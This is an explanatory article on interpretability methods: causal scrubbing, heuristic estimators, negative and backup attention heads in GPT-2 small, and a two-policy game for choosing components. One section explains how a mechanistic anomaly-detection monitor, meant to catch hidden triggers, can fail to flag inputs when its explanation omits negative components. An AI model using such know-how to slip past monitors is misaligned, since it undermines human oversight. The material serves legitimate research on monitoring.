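# Debate and adversarial argument selection for finding the important components of an explanation

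## What it means to explain a network by its components

Adversarial argument selection is a proposed method for finding the parts of a neural network that matter for a given behaviour. Two policies take turns adding information about the network, one to raise an estimate of the behaviour and the other to lower it. A policy is a rule for choosing the next move, and is usually a trained network itself. Each policy has access to what the other has already added, and a fixed procedure computes the estimate. The method is closely related to judged debate, in which two debaters defend opposing answers and a person or model with less knowledge or time gives the verdict.

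A neural network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps, and training sets the millions or billions of numbers in it. Anyone with a copy can read those numbers, but reading them does not reveal why the network gives one answer and not another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does by picking out a small part of it and claiming that this part produces the behaviour, while the rest hardly matters. The claim may be wrong, so they also need a way to test it.

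### Components and ablation

A component is any part of a network or its input that an explanation may include or leave out. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the usual candidates are attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, and the neurons that process each position separately. Connections between these parts can also be components, as can pixels or words in the input. Researchers must choose how large a component is, because the network itself has no single correct division. They can treat a whole layer as one component or split a single head into the different routes its output takes to the network's final output, and this choice affects what any later test can show.

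The standard test of a component's importance is ablation, in which researchers replace the component's activity with something neutral, run the network again and measure the change in performance. Performance should drop if the component is important and change little if it isn't. Deciding what counts as neutral is difficult. Some researchers set the activity to zero, while others use its average over a dataset or its value on another, randomly chosen input.

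Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, argue for replacing a component's activity with its activity on another, randomly chosen input, which they call resampling ablation. They reason that leaving a component out of an explanation implies only that its activity carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would run just as well with the component deleted. A resampled activity has the usual size and spread but does not depend on the current input.

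Zero and mean ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. Suppose a network predicts a quantity, and fixing an irrelevant component at its average pushes every prediction up slightly. Ablation then improves the score on data where the network tends to guess too low, and makes the component look important on data where it guesses too high. Chan and colleagues also give a toy case with three modules. Because this network was trained with dropout, which switches parts off at random during training, it has learned to fall back on the third module whenever the second outputs zero. Setting the second module to zero therefore barely changes performance, even though the network normally relies on it. Replacing the module's activity with its activity on another input doesn't trigger the fallback, so performance drops.

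### Scoring a whole explanation

An explanation usually assigns roles to several components, and ablating them one at a time does not test how they work together. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues developed at the AI safety group Redwood Research, tests the whole explanation at once by swapping every activation that the explanation implies could be swapped without changing the network's behavior.

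The researcher first draws the network as a graph of computations. A second, smaller graph represents the explanation. Its nodes stand for readable features of the input, and the researcher matches each one to a node of the network. The algorithm can then replace a matched node's activity with its activity on any other input that has the same value of the feature, and an unmatched node's activity with its activity on any input at all. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, drawing new random inputs wherever the explanation allows. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well with these replacements as it does intact.

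Their first trial used a small transformer, with three layers of two attention heads each, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. One way to do this is to scan the string from right to left, adding one at each closing parenthesis and subtracting one at each opening one. The string is balanced if the count ends at zero and never drops below zero. In the first explanation, heads 1.0 and 2.0 (layer first, then head, both numbered from zero) check that the count ends at zero, and head 2.1 checks that it never goes negative.

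To score this explanation, the algorithm draws a reference string and keeps its correct label. It runs head 2.1 and everything that feeds it on a second string that agrees with the reference on the never-negative check. It runs heads 1.0 and 2.0 on a third and a fourth string, which both agree with the reference on the ends-at-zero check. All other contributions to the output come from a fifth string, drawn without regard to the reference. The algorithm then compares the reference's label with the network's answer, which combines contributions from four strings that may have little else in common.

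The measure is loss, a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers, and it needs two fixed points to be readable. One is the loss of the intact network. The other is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the strings, which amounts to the explanation that nothing in the network matters. Then

share of loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss).

| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered |
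|---|---|---|
| Intact network, nothing swapped | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Three heads, two checks | 0.52 | 88% |
| Same, with heads 1.0 and 2.0 also checking that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
| More detailed account that also covers what feeds the three heads | 1.22 | 72% |
| Outputs shuffled among strings | 4.30 | 0% |

Scores are strictly comparable only between explanations of similar detail, because a more specific explanation permits more swaps, so an error anywhere in it lowers the score more. The detailed account's 72% therefore does not make it the worst of the three explanations. The 88% alone was not enough to identify which part of the first explanation needed fixing. Chan and colleagues use the percentage to compare explanations, not to measure the fraction of the network understood. It can fall below zero, and it can exceed 100%, for instance when an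 explanation leaves out a negative component, which lowers measured performance when included.

A hypothesis can pass the test and still be wrong. The method also lets the researcher redraw the network's graph in any way that leaves its outputs unchanged, which Chan and colleagues count among the biggest theoretical problems with their approach. The researcher must also decide whether to feed all the unimportant parts from one random input or give each part its own, which makes the test stricter.

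### Estimating a behaviour from arguments

Causal scrubbing has to run the network. In the parenthesis experiments, it did this on 2,000 scrubbed inputs per explanation. The thinking behind it comes from the more ambitious idea of calculating the network's behaviour from its structure, starting with a crude guess and correcting it one argument at a time.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls the procedure that would do this a heuristic estimator. It is an efficient program that takes a precisely defined quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a numerical best guess at X based on those arguments. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof, a heuristic estimator always returns an estimate, even with no arguments, and any later argument may change it.

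To produce a guess from almost nothing, the estimator needs a default, and the default is the presumption of independence. For two quantities X and Y about whose relationship no argument has supplied anything, it sets

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y],

where E stands for the average value. Mathematicians reason this way all the time. A number near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N, and the known corrections raise that figure by only about 30%. The same reasoning gives the same count for pairs x and x + 1, and there it fails completely, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Once someone points that out, the estimate collapses. The default is a starting point that arguments can overturn.

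A very small circuit shows how an argument does its work. Take two independent random inputs z₁ and z₂, each from the standard normal distribution (average 0, variance 1), and let the circuit compute

(z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂).

What is its average output? The simplest estimator, mean propagation, carries averages through the circuit gate by gate and treats the inputs to every multiplication as independent. The first factor averages 0 and the second averages 1, so the estimate is 0 × 1 = 0. But both factors contain z₂. When z₂ is high they are both high, and when it is low they are both low. Covariance measures this tendency to move together, and for any two quantities the exact rule is

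E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

Here the covariance of the two factors equals the variance of z₂, which is 1. Tracking it changes the estimate to 0 + 1 = 1, which is the true average. Multiplying out the brackets confirms this, since z₂² is the only term that does not average to zero.

Covariance propagation computes a covariance for every pair of nodes in a circuit. With n nodes the work grows as n², and a network with a million activations has about half a trillion pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe a version that takes less computation, sparse covariance propagation, in which an argument is a list of pairs to track. The estimator computes the covariances on the list and sets all others to zero. Given several arguments, it merges their lists.

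In this setting, making an argument means choosing components. To argue "track the covariance between these two nodes" is to claim that their connection matters to the answer, and the estimator may ignore any pair that isn't mentioned. Causal scrubbing works the same way, with arguments such as "include head 2.1". Its shuffled baseline treats the network's output as independent of the correct label, and each component added to the explanation restores some of the dependence and moves the estimated loss away from 4.30.

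Arguments can also depend on one another. In the small circuit, the sparse estimator reaches the covariance of the two factors in steps, from the variance of z₂, to the covariance of z₂ with 1 + z₂, to the covariance of 1 + z₂ with z₁ + z₂. If the list omits any of the three, the estimate drops back to 0. A pair that seems to contribute nothing when added alone may therefore be necessary in combination with others.

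Ignoring pairs can make an estimate impossible as well as inaccurate. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, X and Y have covariance 0.9, Y and Z have covariance 0.9, and the pair X and Z is unlisted. The sparse estimator then gives −1.2 as the average of (X − 2Y + Z)², but the average of a square can't be negative. Christiano and colleagues set out six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including that it should respect proofs, such as the proof that a square is never negative. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

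Christiano and colleagues also extended the method from averages and covariances to higher-order cumulants, which capture relations among three or more quantities at once. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* to estimate the average output of wide neural networks. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method beat running random inputs and averaging the outputs, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But those networks had random weights, and the method chose which cumulants to keep by general rules, mainly their order, so no one had to find the ones that mattered in a particular network. Training gives a network its own structure, which someone or something has to point out to the estimator. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where this work began,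 calls such pointers "advice" and writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

### Why a true argument can make an estimate worse

A valid proof never makes a belief less accurate, regardless of who supplies it or why, but a heuristic argument can move an estimate away from the truth even when every detail in it is true.

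Christiano and colleagues show how a correct argument can make an estimate worse, using a sum A + B + C in which each term is either +1 or −1. With no arguments, the estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises it to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2. The proof correctly establishes that the sum lies between −1 and 3. The error grew because the estimator counts terms that no one has examined as 0 by default.

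If the signs are random and the revealed term is picked without regard to its value, the argument still brings the estimate closer three times in four and reduces the average squared error from 3 to 2. These figures no longer hold if the person choosing the term knows its value and cherry-picks, which means choosing true arguments because they push the estimate toward the answer that person wants.

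The same thing happens with components. If we subtract z₁² from the circuit above, it computes (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) − z₁². The true average is now 1 − 1 = 0, which mean propagation gets right by luck. A first argument, which tracks the covariance in the first product, moves the estimate to 1. The estimate returns to 0 only when a second argument accounts for the variance of z₁. Both arguments are correct, but someone who heard only the first would have a worse estimate than someone who heard neither.

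### Two meanings of convergence

Whether a process of adding arguments "converges" can mean two different things, and writing on the subject uses the word for both.

An estimate converges if it approaches the true value as more arguments come in. Whether it does depends on the estimator, the quantity being estimated, and the order in which the arguments arrive. Even a complete set of arguments may not be enough. Given every pair, sparse covariance propagation produces the same estimate as full covariance propagation, which assumes that relations among three or more quantities follow the pattern of a normal distribution. Take a circuit that computes z⁶, for a standard normal z, by multiplying z² by its own square. Tracking every covariance gives an estimate of 7, but the true average is 15. The missing 8 comes from a three-way relation that no list of pairs can express.

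The two policies that choose the arguments learn by playing against each other, so an improvement in one changes the problem the other faces. Training converges if they reach strategies that neither can improve on. They may instead cycle, as rock-paper-scissors players do when each keeps switching to beat what the other has been playing, or they may collapse into repeating the same few moves regardless of which network is being studied.

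Neither property implies the other. In the z⁶ circuit, a policy trained to raise the estimate will, given enough turns, learn to list every pair that raises it, and its opponent has no pair that lowers it. Neither policy can then do better, so training has converged and the estimate stays at 7.

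## Why a search for supporting components misses part of the mechanism

Someone explaining a network usually wants a short list of components that reproduces its performance. An automated search adds components until the list's score matches the network's, then stops. If some components lower the score, the search can stop too early, because the list can match the network's score while leaving out both a component that helps and one that hurts.

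### A network with three components

Suppose a network's score on some task is the sum of contributions from three components, A, B and C. A and B each add 4 and C subtracts 4, so the whole network scores 4, and it scores 0 with all three ablated. A alone or B alone also scores 4, so a search for the smallest explanation that matches the network's score could return just A. That explanation omits B and C, although each has as large an effect as A.

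The result gives no sign that B and C are missing. Adding B alone raises the score to 8 and adding C alone lowers it to 0, so adding either one makes the match worse. Adding both returns the score to 4, so the longer explanation appears to have no benefit. A search for the highest score instead of the closest match finds B, but it stops at 8 and never includes C.

This may be harmless if the aim is just to find some part of the network that scores 4, but not if someone relies on the explanation to judge new inputs.

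### The cost in anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to notice when a network produces an ordinary-looking answer through an unusual mechanism, for instance because the input contains a hidden trigger. The monitor starts with an explanation that accounts for the network's good performance on trusted inputs. For each new input, it keeps the components in that explanation and ablates the rest. If the remaining components no longer account for the network's performance, the network must be relying on something outside the explanation, and the monitor flags the input.

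Now take a new input on which B contributes nothing and a new component, D, adds 4 in its place.

| Components included | Score on trusted inputs | Score on the new input |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 8 | 4 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 0 |
| Whole network | 4 | 4 |

If the explanation is A alone, it predicts 4 on the new input, which matches the network's score, so the monitor doesn't flag the input. An explanation made up of A, B and C predicts 0, and the monitor flags the mismatch. In the real network, C is always present and something has to offset it, which B does on trusted inputs and D does on the new input. An explanation that leaves out C can match the score without including B or D, so it can't show that D has replaced B.

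The example assumes that contributions add up, which they often don't. It is still relevant in practice because trained networks do have negative components.

### Negative heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known cases come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model is given sentences that name two people and stop just before one of the names should be repeated. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measures the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the other name. This difference averages 3.56, and the model scores the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

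To find the heads that act directly on the output, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution with the one it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names, which carries no information about the right answer. Replacing the contribution of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Replacing the contribution of head 10.7 or 11.10 increased the logit difference. These "negative name movers" also attend to names, but they lower the score of whichever name they attend to.

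Their full explanation is a circuit, meaning a subset of components that carries out the task, and it contains 26 heads. With everything outside it ablated, the logit difference is 3.10, which is 0.46 below the whole model's. They also tried a naive circuit that leaves out the two negative heads and eight "backup" heads (described below), and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's. A search for a small, accurate explanation would therefore choose the circuit without the negative heads, because it is both smaller and closer to the whole model.

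The results from Wang and colleagues also give the size of the negative heads' effect.

| Heads removed from the 26-head circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| Both | 4.07 |

Removing both heads raises performance by almost a third, but removing either one alone barely changes it. The joint effect is 0.97, while the two separate effects add up to 0.20. Anyone who ablated one head at a time would probably dismiss them both.

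### Why networks have components that lower the score

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text and found that it is mostly useful there, which may explain why training left it in place. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". When they ablated everything the head does except this copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. Removing the head's entire direct effect turned the model from overconfident to underconfident.

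In the sentences about Mary and John, the name that the earlier heads copy is the right answer, so suppressing it lowers performance. "Negative" therefore describes a component's effect on one measure over one set of inputs, and the same component may be positive elsewhere. McDougall and colleagues warn that searching only for a task's positive components may miss negative heads and so give an unfaithful account of the model.

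Copy suppression also explains the lopsided results in the table. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a name, there is less left for head 11.10 to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more.

Negative components also appear in some other models. In GPT-2 Medium, McDougall and colleagues searched for heads that attend to whatever the model is about to predict, and the two clearest hits were among the three most negative heads on the indirect-object task. They found weaker instances in the Pythia models. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on larger models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, that ranked attention heads by SHAP value, a way of dividing credit for a result among many contributors. Zeroing a few heads with extreme values improved accuracy, but zeroing more made it collapse. In the smaller model, this happened after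 100 to 400 heads, depending on the task and on which end of the ranking the heads came from. The paper suggests that competing circuits had been interfering with each other. That is consistent with negative components, but it is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 results because setting activity to zero can change performance for unrelated reasons.

### Self-repair after ablation

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail at the task. Other heads that normally contribute little did the copying instead, and the eight strongest of these are the backup name movers. The negative heads' opposition also weakened, and head 10.7 even began to help.

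Researchers call this compensation self-repair. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of it on this task to the two negative heads, which suppress "Mary" less when the name movers are gone because the model's prediction favours it less. Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which attend more to the name when the name movers stop copying it.

A search that ranks components by their effect in the intact network is poorly suited to finding either group. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their version of the task, ablating the three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. They also tested how well various scores distinguish the eight backups from the other heads, measured by the chance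 that a random backup outranks a random non-backup, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best standard score, computed on the intact model, reached 0.665. Scoring each head by how much its importance grows once the name movers are ablated reached 0.941.

They also prove that the weakness extends beyond the scores they tried. A backup that is completely dormant in the intact network can have the same activity, gradient and (zero) ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score calculated from those three quantities can separate them. Their own method, however, needs someone to supply the list of primary components first. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, it did no better than chance at finding the backups.

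Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the effect. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they turned the true-or-false signal in them down by degrees. Write λ for the strength of the signal, with λ = 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is fully reversed. Over this range the contribution of a later component followed a straight line,

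contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that component. If γ is negative, the component pushes back in proportion to the core's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of 81 later components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. They had picked components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion says little about networks in general. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, all seven heads that followed the rule were counterweights.

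A component can look dormant in the intact network and seem to become active once the signal is gone, even though its response to the core has not changed. For example, a component with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 with the signal and 2 without it.

One rule may not cover all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares two interventions on Pythia-410M's retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. Removing these heads entirely made selected backup heads contribute more. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to certain later heads hardly affected the backup heads, but copy-suppression heads responded. The two groups seem to react to different signals, although a counterweight could still receive the core's signal by an indirect path.

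### The completeness test

Wang and colleagues saw that matching the model's score was not enough, and proposed a further test. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference. A tester picks any set K of the circuit's components, removes it from both, and computes

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

A circuit is complete if, for every possible set of components K, removing K from both the circuit and the full model leaves only a small gap between their performance. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits and needs only one of them to succeed. An explanation that lists just one matches the model perfectly. But if K is that sub-circuit, removing it leaves nothing in the explanation, while the model still succeeds using the other sub-circuit, so the gap is large.

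The right K is hard to find because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. Neither method found a serious gap in the full circuit, though both found one in the naive circuit. They then built K greedily, adding one head at a time to widen the gap. This search found sets with a gap as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, and by this test the full circuit did about as badly as the naive one. The sets mixed heads of several kinds, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common. Three of the four sets they list contain the negative head 10.7.

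That is a strong argument for having a tester search for the worst case instead of sampling at random. Finding the components a circuit lacks can also help narrow the gap. Gong and colleagues cut one circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24 by adding the backup heads their method had found.

An explanation can omit components and still pass a perfect search for K. For the explanation of the three-component network that lists only A, there are just two sets to try. Removing nothing leaves both the explanation and the network at 4. Removing A leaves the explanation at 0 and the network also at 0, because B and C add up to 0. The explanation passes even though it omits B and C.

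The outcome depends on how C works. Suppose C behaves like a copy-suppression head and subtracts 4 only while A is active. Removing A then also stops C, the network scores 4 from B, and the gap of 4 reveals the omission. The test therefore catches a negative component that reacts to what the tester removes, but it can miss one that keeps cancelling something else. To catch that kind, a tester must be able to add components that the explanation left out, as the opponent can in adversarial argument selection.

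*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure, which is how far the model's behaviour moves when the circuit is deleted. The assumption is that deleting a more complete circuit leaves less of the behaviour intact. The paper considers three ways two inputs can combine. If either input is enough (an OR gate) or the two add up (an "ADDER" gate), the measure can detect that a circuit listing only one input is incomplete. If both are necessary (an AND gate), deleting one already disables the gate, so the measure can't detect that the other is missing. In the three-component network, with distance measured by the score, the measure favours listing A and B, because deleting them moves the score furthest, from 4 to −4. This recovers B but leaves out C.

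Completeness may also be too strict a requirement. If a network has a main route and a backup, a monitor should arguably flag an input that only the backup handles, but it would not if the explanation covered both routes. For anomaly detection, it may therefore be acceptable to leave out the backup, whereas leaving out a negative component hides a change in the main route.

### Errors that cancel between inputs

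B and C cancel on each input. Causal scrubbing can also miss errors that cancel across inputs, because its result is usually an average.

Suppose a network is meant to add four numbers: three digits from 0 to 9 and a last number that is either +1 or −1. Its answer is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. Under the false hypothesis that the network ignores the last number, scrubbing may replace that number with the last number from a random input.

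- Half the time the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1. The answer drops by 2, which happens to correct the flaw, and the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time +1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average is still 2. Shuffling the outputs gives an error of about 6, so the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100%, of the loss, even though it is wrong about which inputs the network uses.

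An even simpler case has two random bits as input. The right answer is 1 when they differ, but the network returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. Under the false hypothesis that only the second bit matters, scrubbing randomises the first, and the network is still wrong half the time. This case is less troubling than the sum because the network was already at chance, so there was no real performance to explain. Both cases depend on the network making mistakes, which let the swaps improve some answers while they spoil others. If a network makes no errors, swaps can't improve any of its answers, so nothing can offset the damage.

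Checking inputs one by one would expose the false hypothesis about the sum, because the error changes by 2 on half of them. But sometimes a researcher wants to explain the average, and a network may contain random interference that alters individual answers without affecting overall performance. A test on every input would penalise an explanation for leaving out that noise. A researcher could instead keep the average but let an adversary choose among the permitted swaps. Here the adversary would always make the last number +1. The error would then stay at 2 for half the inputs and rise to 4 for the rest, so the average would be 3 and the hypothesis would fail.

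### Cherry-picking in general

A search that includes components only when they raise the score is cherry-picking, even if nobody intends to mislead. When there are many small components, the resulting distortion can be very large.

If a sum has 10,000 terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01 at random, its variance is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. Its standard deviation is therefore also 1, and the true total will nearly always lie between −3 and 3. Before any terms are revealed, a heuristic estimator sensibly gives 0. If only positive terms are then revealed, the estimate rises to 1 after 100 terms (1% of all terms) and to 5 after 500. The true sum would reach 5 by chance less than once in a million times. Once all of the roughly 5,000 positive terms are revealed, the estimate is about 50.

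Revealing 5,000 terms without regard to sign would have left a typical error of about 0.7, whereas the cherry-picker's 5,000 arguments, all true, left an error of about 50. Bringing the estimate back within 1 of the truth would require revealing about 4,900 of the 5,000 negative terms. Christiano and colleagues say that, in general, with n such terms and a standard deviation of ε, cherry-picking can shift the estimate by an amount on the order of ε√n. The error persists until the estimator has seen a large fraction of the terms, and with infinitely many terms it may never go away.

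Christiano and colleagues point out that a heuristic estimator, as they define it, receives only the arguments and assumes nothing about where they came from. It therefore cannot distinguish 5,000 terms picked at random from 5,000 picked for their sign. If it knew how a biased source had chosen its arguments, it could in principle discount them. Learning that an argument was the strongest available for a high estimate is evidence that no stronger one exists, and the estimator could revise the estimate accordingly. Without that knowledge, any correction has to come from the choice of arguments, for example from a second policy that is rewarded for revealing the negative terms.

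## How two policies take turns choosing components

Chan and colleagues end their draft on causal scrubbing by proposing a two-player adversarial game scored by a similar algorithm, an idea they credit largely to ARC. They had hoped for something like a proof checker, which accepts an explanation only if it is right. But they suspect that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard, which would mean there is no known efficient way to do it.

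An adversary can test an explanation by adding details to it and seeing whether the score changes. If an addition changes the score considerably, the explanation had left out something important. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022, the adversary makes the additions that change the scrubbed behaviour most. In ARC's formulation, two opposed policies take turns choosing components.

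Chan and colleagues wanted a procedure that would lead to correct explanations whatever the goals of the people or programs proposing them. Researchers could then accept explanations from strangers or an automated search.

### Combining the two sides' arguments

When two sides build one explanation, the estimator needs a rule for merging what they add. Causal scrubbing can treat an explanation as a list of permitted swaps between inputs. The merged explanation permits a swap only if both originals permit it, an operation Chan and colleagues call "join". An addition can therefore only remove permitted swaps.

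One of their examples shows why this helps. A model receives a number and a game mode, which is easy or hard equally often, and must guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version that it cannot compute. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in either mode. The model's best strategy is to guess in easy mode, for an average of 0.5 points, and to answer "I don't know" in hard mode, which gives an overall average of 0.25.

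One false explanation is that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. Scrubbing replaces each input with one for which the explanation predicts the same output. Half the replacements for a hard input are easy inputs on which the model's guess happens to be correct for the original, so the average score on hard inputs rises from 0 to 5. Half the replacements for an easy input are hard inputs, on which the model declines, so the average on easy inputs falls to 0.25. The overall score is about 2.6, more than ten times the real score.

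An opponent can lower the score with one argument that the output also depends on the game mode. Once this argument is joined to the explanation, swapped inputs must also have the same mode. Hard inputs then replace only hard inputs, the model declines as it really does, and the score returns to 0.25.

A policy can also argue that two parts of the network are linked without claiming that either is important. Suppose a network's output contains noise, which its graph represents as two identical terms. Because the terms are identical, the variance of their sum is four times that of one term. If scrubbing draws them from two different inputs, the variance is only twice as large, and the network looks more accurate than it is. The opponent can correct this by requiring both terms to come from the same input. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix recommends drawing unimportant activations separately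 by default, so that either policy can ask for them to be drawn together.

Joining fails when the two sides redraw the network's graph in incompatible ways. Chan and colleagues call this "a pretty bad problem" because redrawing matters in practice, and they report that ARC had worked on it for a while without solving it. Fixing the list of components in advance avoids the problem, but then neither side can argue about anything smaller than a listed component.

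### The procedure

Chan and colleagues did not specify the order of turns, when a player may pass or when the game ends. With a fixed list of components, a simple version goes like this:

1. Ablate every component. The network's score in this state is the starting estimate.
2. The maximiser, the policy that wants a high estimate, adds an argument no longer than an agreed limit, for example "include this component". The estimator recomputes the score.
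3. The minimiser, which has access to the network, the list so far and the new estimate, adds an argument that lowers the estimate.
4. The players keep alternating, and neither can take anything off the list. A player passes if no permitted argument would move the estimate its way by more than a set minimum.
5. The game ends when both players pass in succession or when they reach a maximum number of turns. The output is the list of arguments together with the final estimate.

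Write G(X | π₁, …, πₙ) for the estimator's guess at a quantity X given n arguments. If both players looked ahead perfectly, the final estimate after n turns would be

max over π₁, min over π₂, max over π₃, … of G(X | π₁, π₂, …, πₙ).

Each player chooses its argument based on the arguments already chosen and the best replies that could follow. Passing counts as an empty argument.

### The three-component network

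Take the network in which A and B each add 4 and C subtracts 4, and let each player list one component per turn.

| Turn | Player | Adds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 |
| 1 | Maximiser | A | 4 |
| 2 | Minimiser | C | 0 |
| 3 | Maximiser | B | 4 |
| 4 | Minimiser | Passes | 4 |
| 5 | Maximiser | Passes | 4 |

The game finds all three components, and the monitor that uses this list would flag the input on which D has taken B's place.

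The minimiser's choice of C makes B worth naming. With only A on the list, the estimate already equals the network's score, so adding B would make the match worse. Once C is on the list, the estimate is 4 too low, and adding B raises it back to the network's score.

The estimate matches the network after both turn 1 and turn 3, so a rule that ended the game at the first match would return only A. The players have to continue until neither can change the estimate.

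An opponent would still be needed if outputs were compared input by input. A reply in the discussion below the *Causal scrubbing* appendix gives the example of a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). An explanation that includes only one sin(x) matches the network's output on every input but leaves out two of the three terms. An opponent who could add the negative term would bring the output to zero, and the explanation would then have to include the other positive term.

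### Turn order and limits

Who goes first doesn't affect the final result of the three-component game if it runs to the end. If the minimiser starts, the estimate is −4 after C, 0 after A and, once the minimiser has passed, 4 after B. The order does matter if the game stops after three turns. By then, the players have listed every component if the maximiser started, but if the minimiser started, they haven't listed B and the estimate is 0.

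Giving both sides the same number of turns can also favour one of them. Suppose we replace C with four small components that each subtract 1. After four turns the list holds A, B and two of the small components, and the estimate is 6 instead of 4. The minimiser needs two more turns to finish, while the maximiser can only pass. A fixed number of turns therefore disadvantages the side with many small components.

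The number of components a player can add in one move still needs a limit. Otherwise a player could add half the network at once, and the list would be accurate but useless as an explanation. The minimum effect in step 4 also keeps the list short. Almost every component of a real network changes the score slightly, so without a minimum the game would continue until the list contained nearly everything. But small omissions can add up. If 30,000 connections each raise the score by 0.001 and none has a large enough effect to be listed, the estimate will be 30 too low.

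Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest limiting an argument's length with a budget for how much the explanation may reduce entropy (the randomness left in the choice of swaps), rather than by counting components. If the dataset has 1,024 inputs, a part of the network that the explanation ignores can take its activity from any of them, which gives 10 bits of randomness. Requiring that input to agree with the original on a yes-or-no feature that splits the data evenly leaves 512 choices and removes 1 bit. Requiring the original input itself leaves one choice and removes all 10 bits. Naming the feature that a component carries therefore uses much less of the budget than including the whole component.

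### The cost of greedy play

The simplest player is greedy. On each turn it tries every unlisted component, measures the estimate and keeps the best one. With N components and k turns this takes

N + (N − 1) + … + (N − k + 1) = k(2N − k + 1)/2

evaluations, or about kN when k is much smaller than N.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 layers of neurons, so counting each head and each layer of neurons as one component gives N = 156. A list of 26 components would take about 3,700 evaluations. The model also has roughly 32,000 connections between its parts, and a list of 500 connections would take about 16 million evaluations. Each evaluation means running the network on a whole set of inputs. Scoring with causal scrubbing can take far more computation, because it follows every path through the explanation separately. Redwood Research acknowledged that in the worst case the computation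 grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

Discarding most connections before play begins can save work. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) ranks GPT-2 small's connections by a quick approximation of their effect on a behaviour and keeps the top 3,000. Greedy play for 500 turns would then need about 1.4 million evaluations. But neither player can choose a discarded connection. On four versions of a task about completing a computer program's documentation, the 3,000 connections together had a faithfulness of only 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 means that the model's predictions do not change and 0 is the result with every connection cut. A quick ranking based on the intact network is also likely to miss backups that are dormant there.

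Perfect play is infeasible because there are too many possible selections. Four turns with 156 components already allow about 24 million, and the number grows rapidly with each further turn.

### Components that interact

If each component's effect were always the same, there would be little reason to play a game. A researcher could measure every component once, in N evaluations, and rank them by effect. The maximiser would then choose from the top of the ranking down, and the minimiser from the bottom up. The three-component network would need three measurements, one each for A, B and C.

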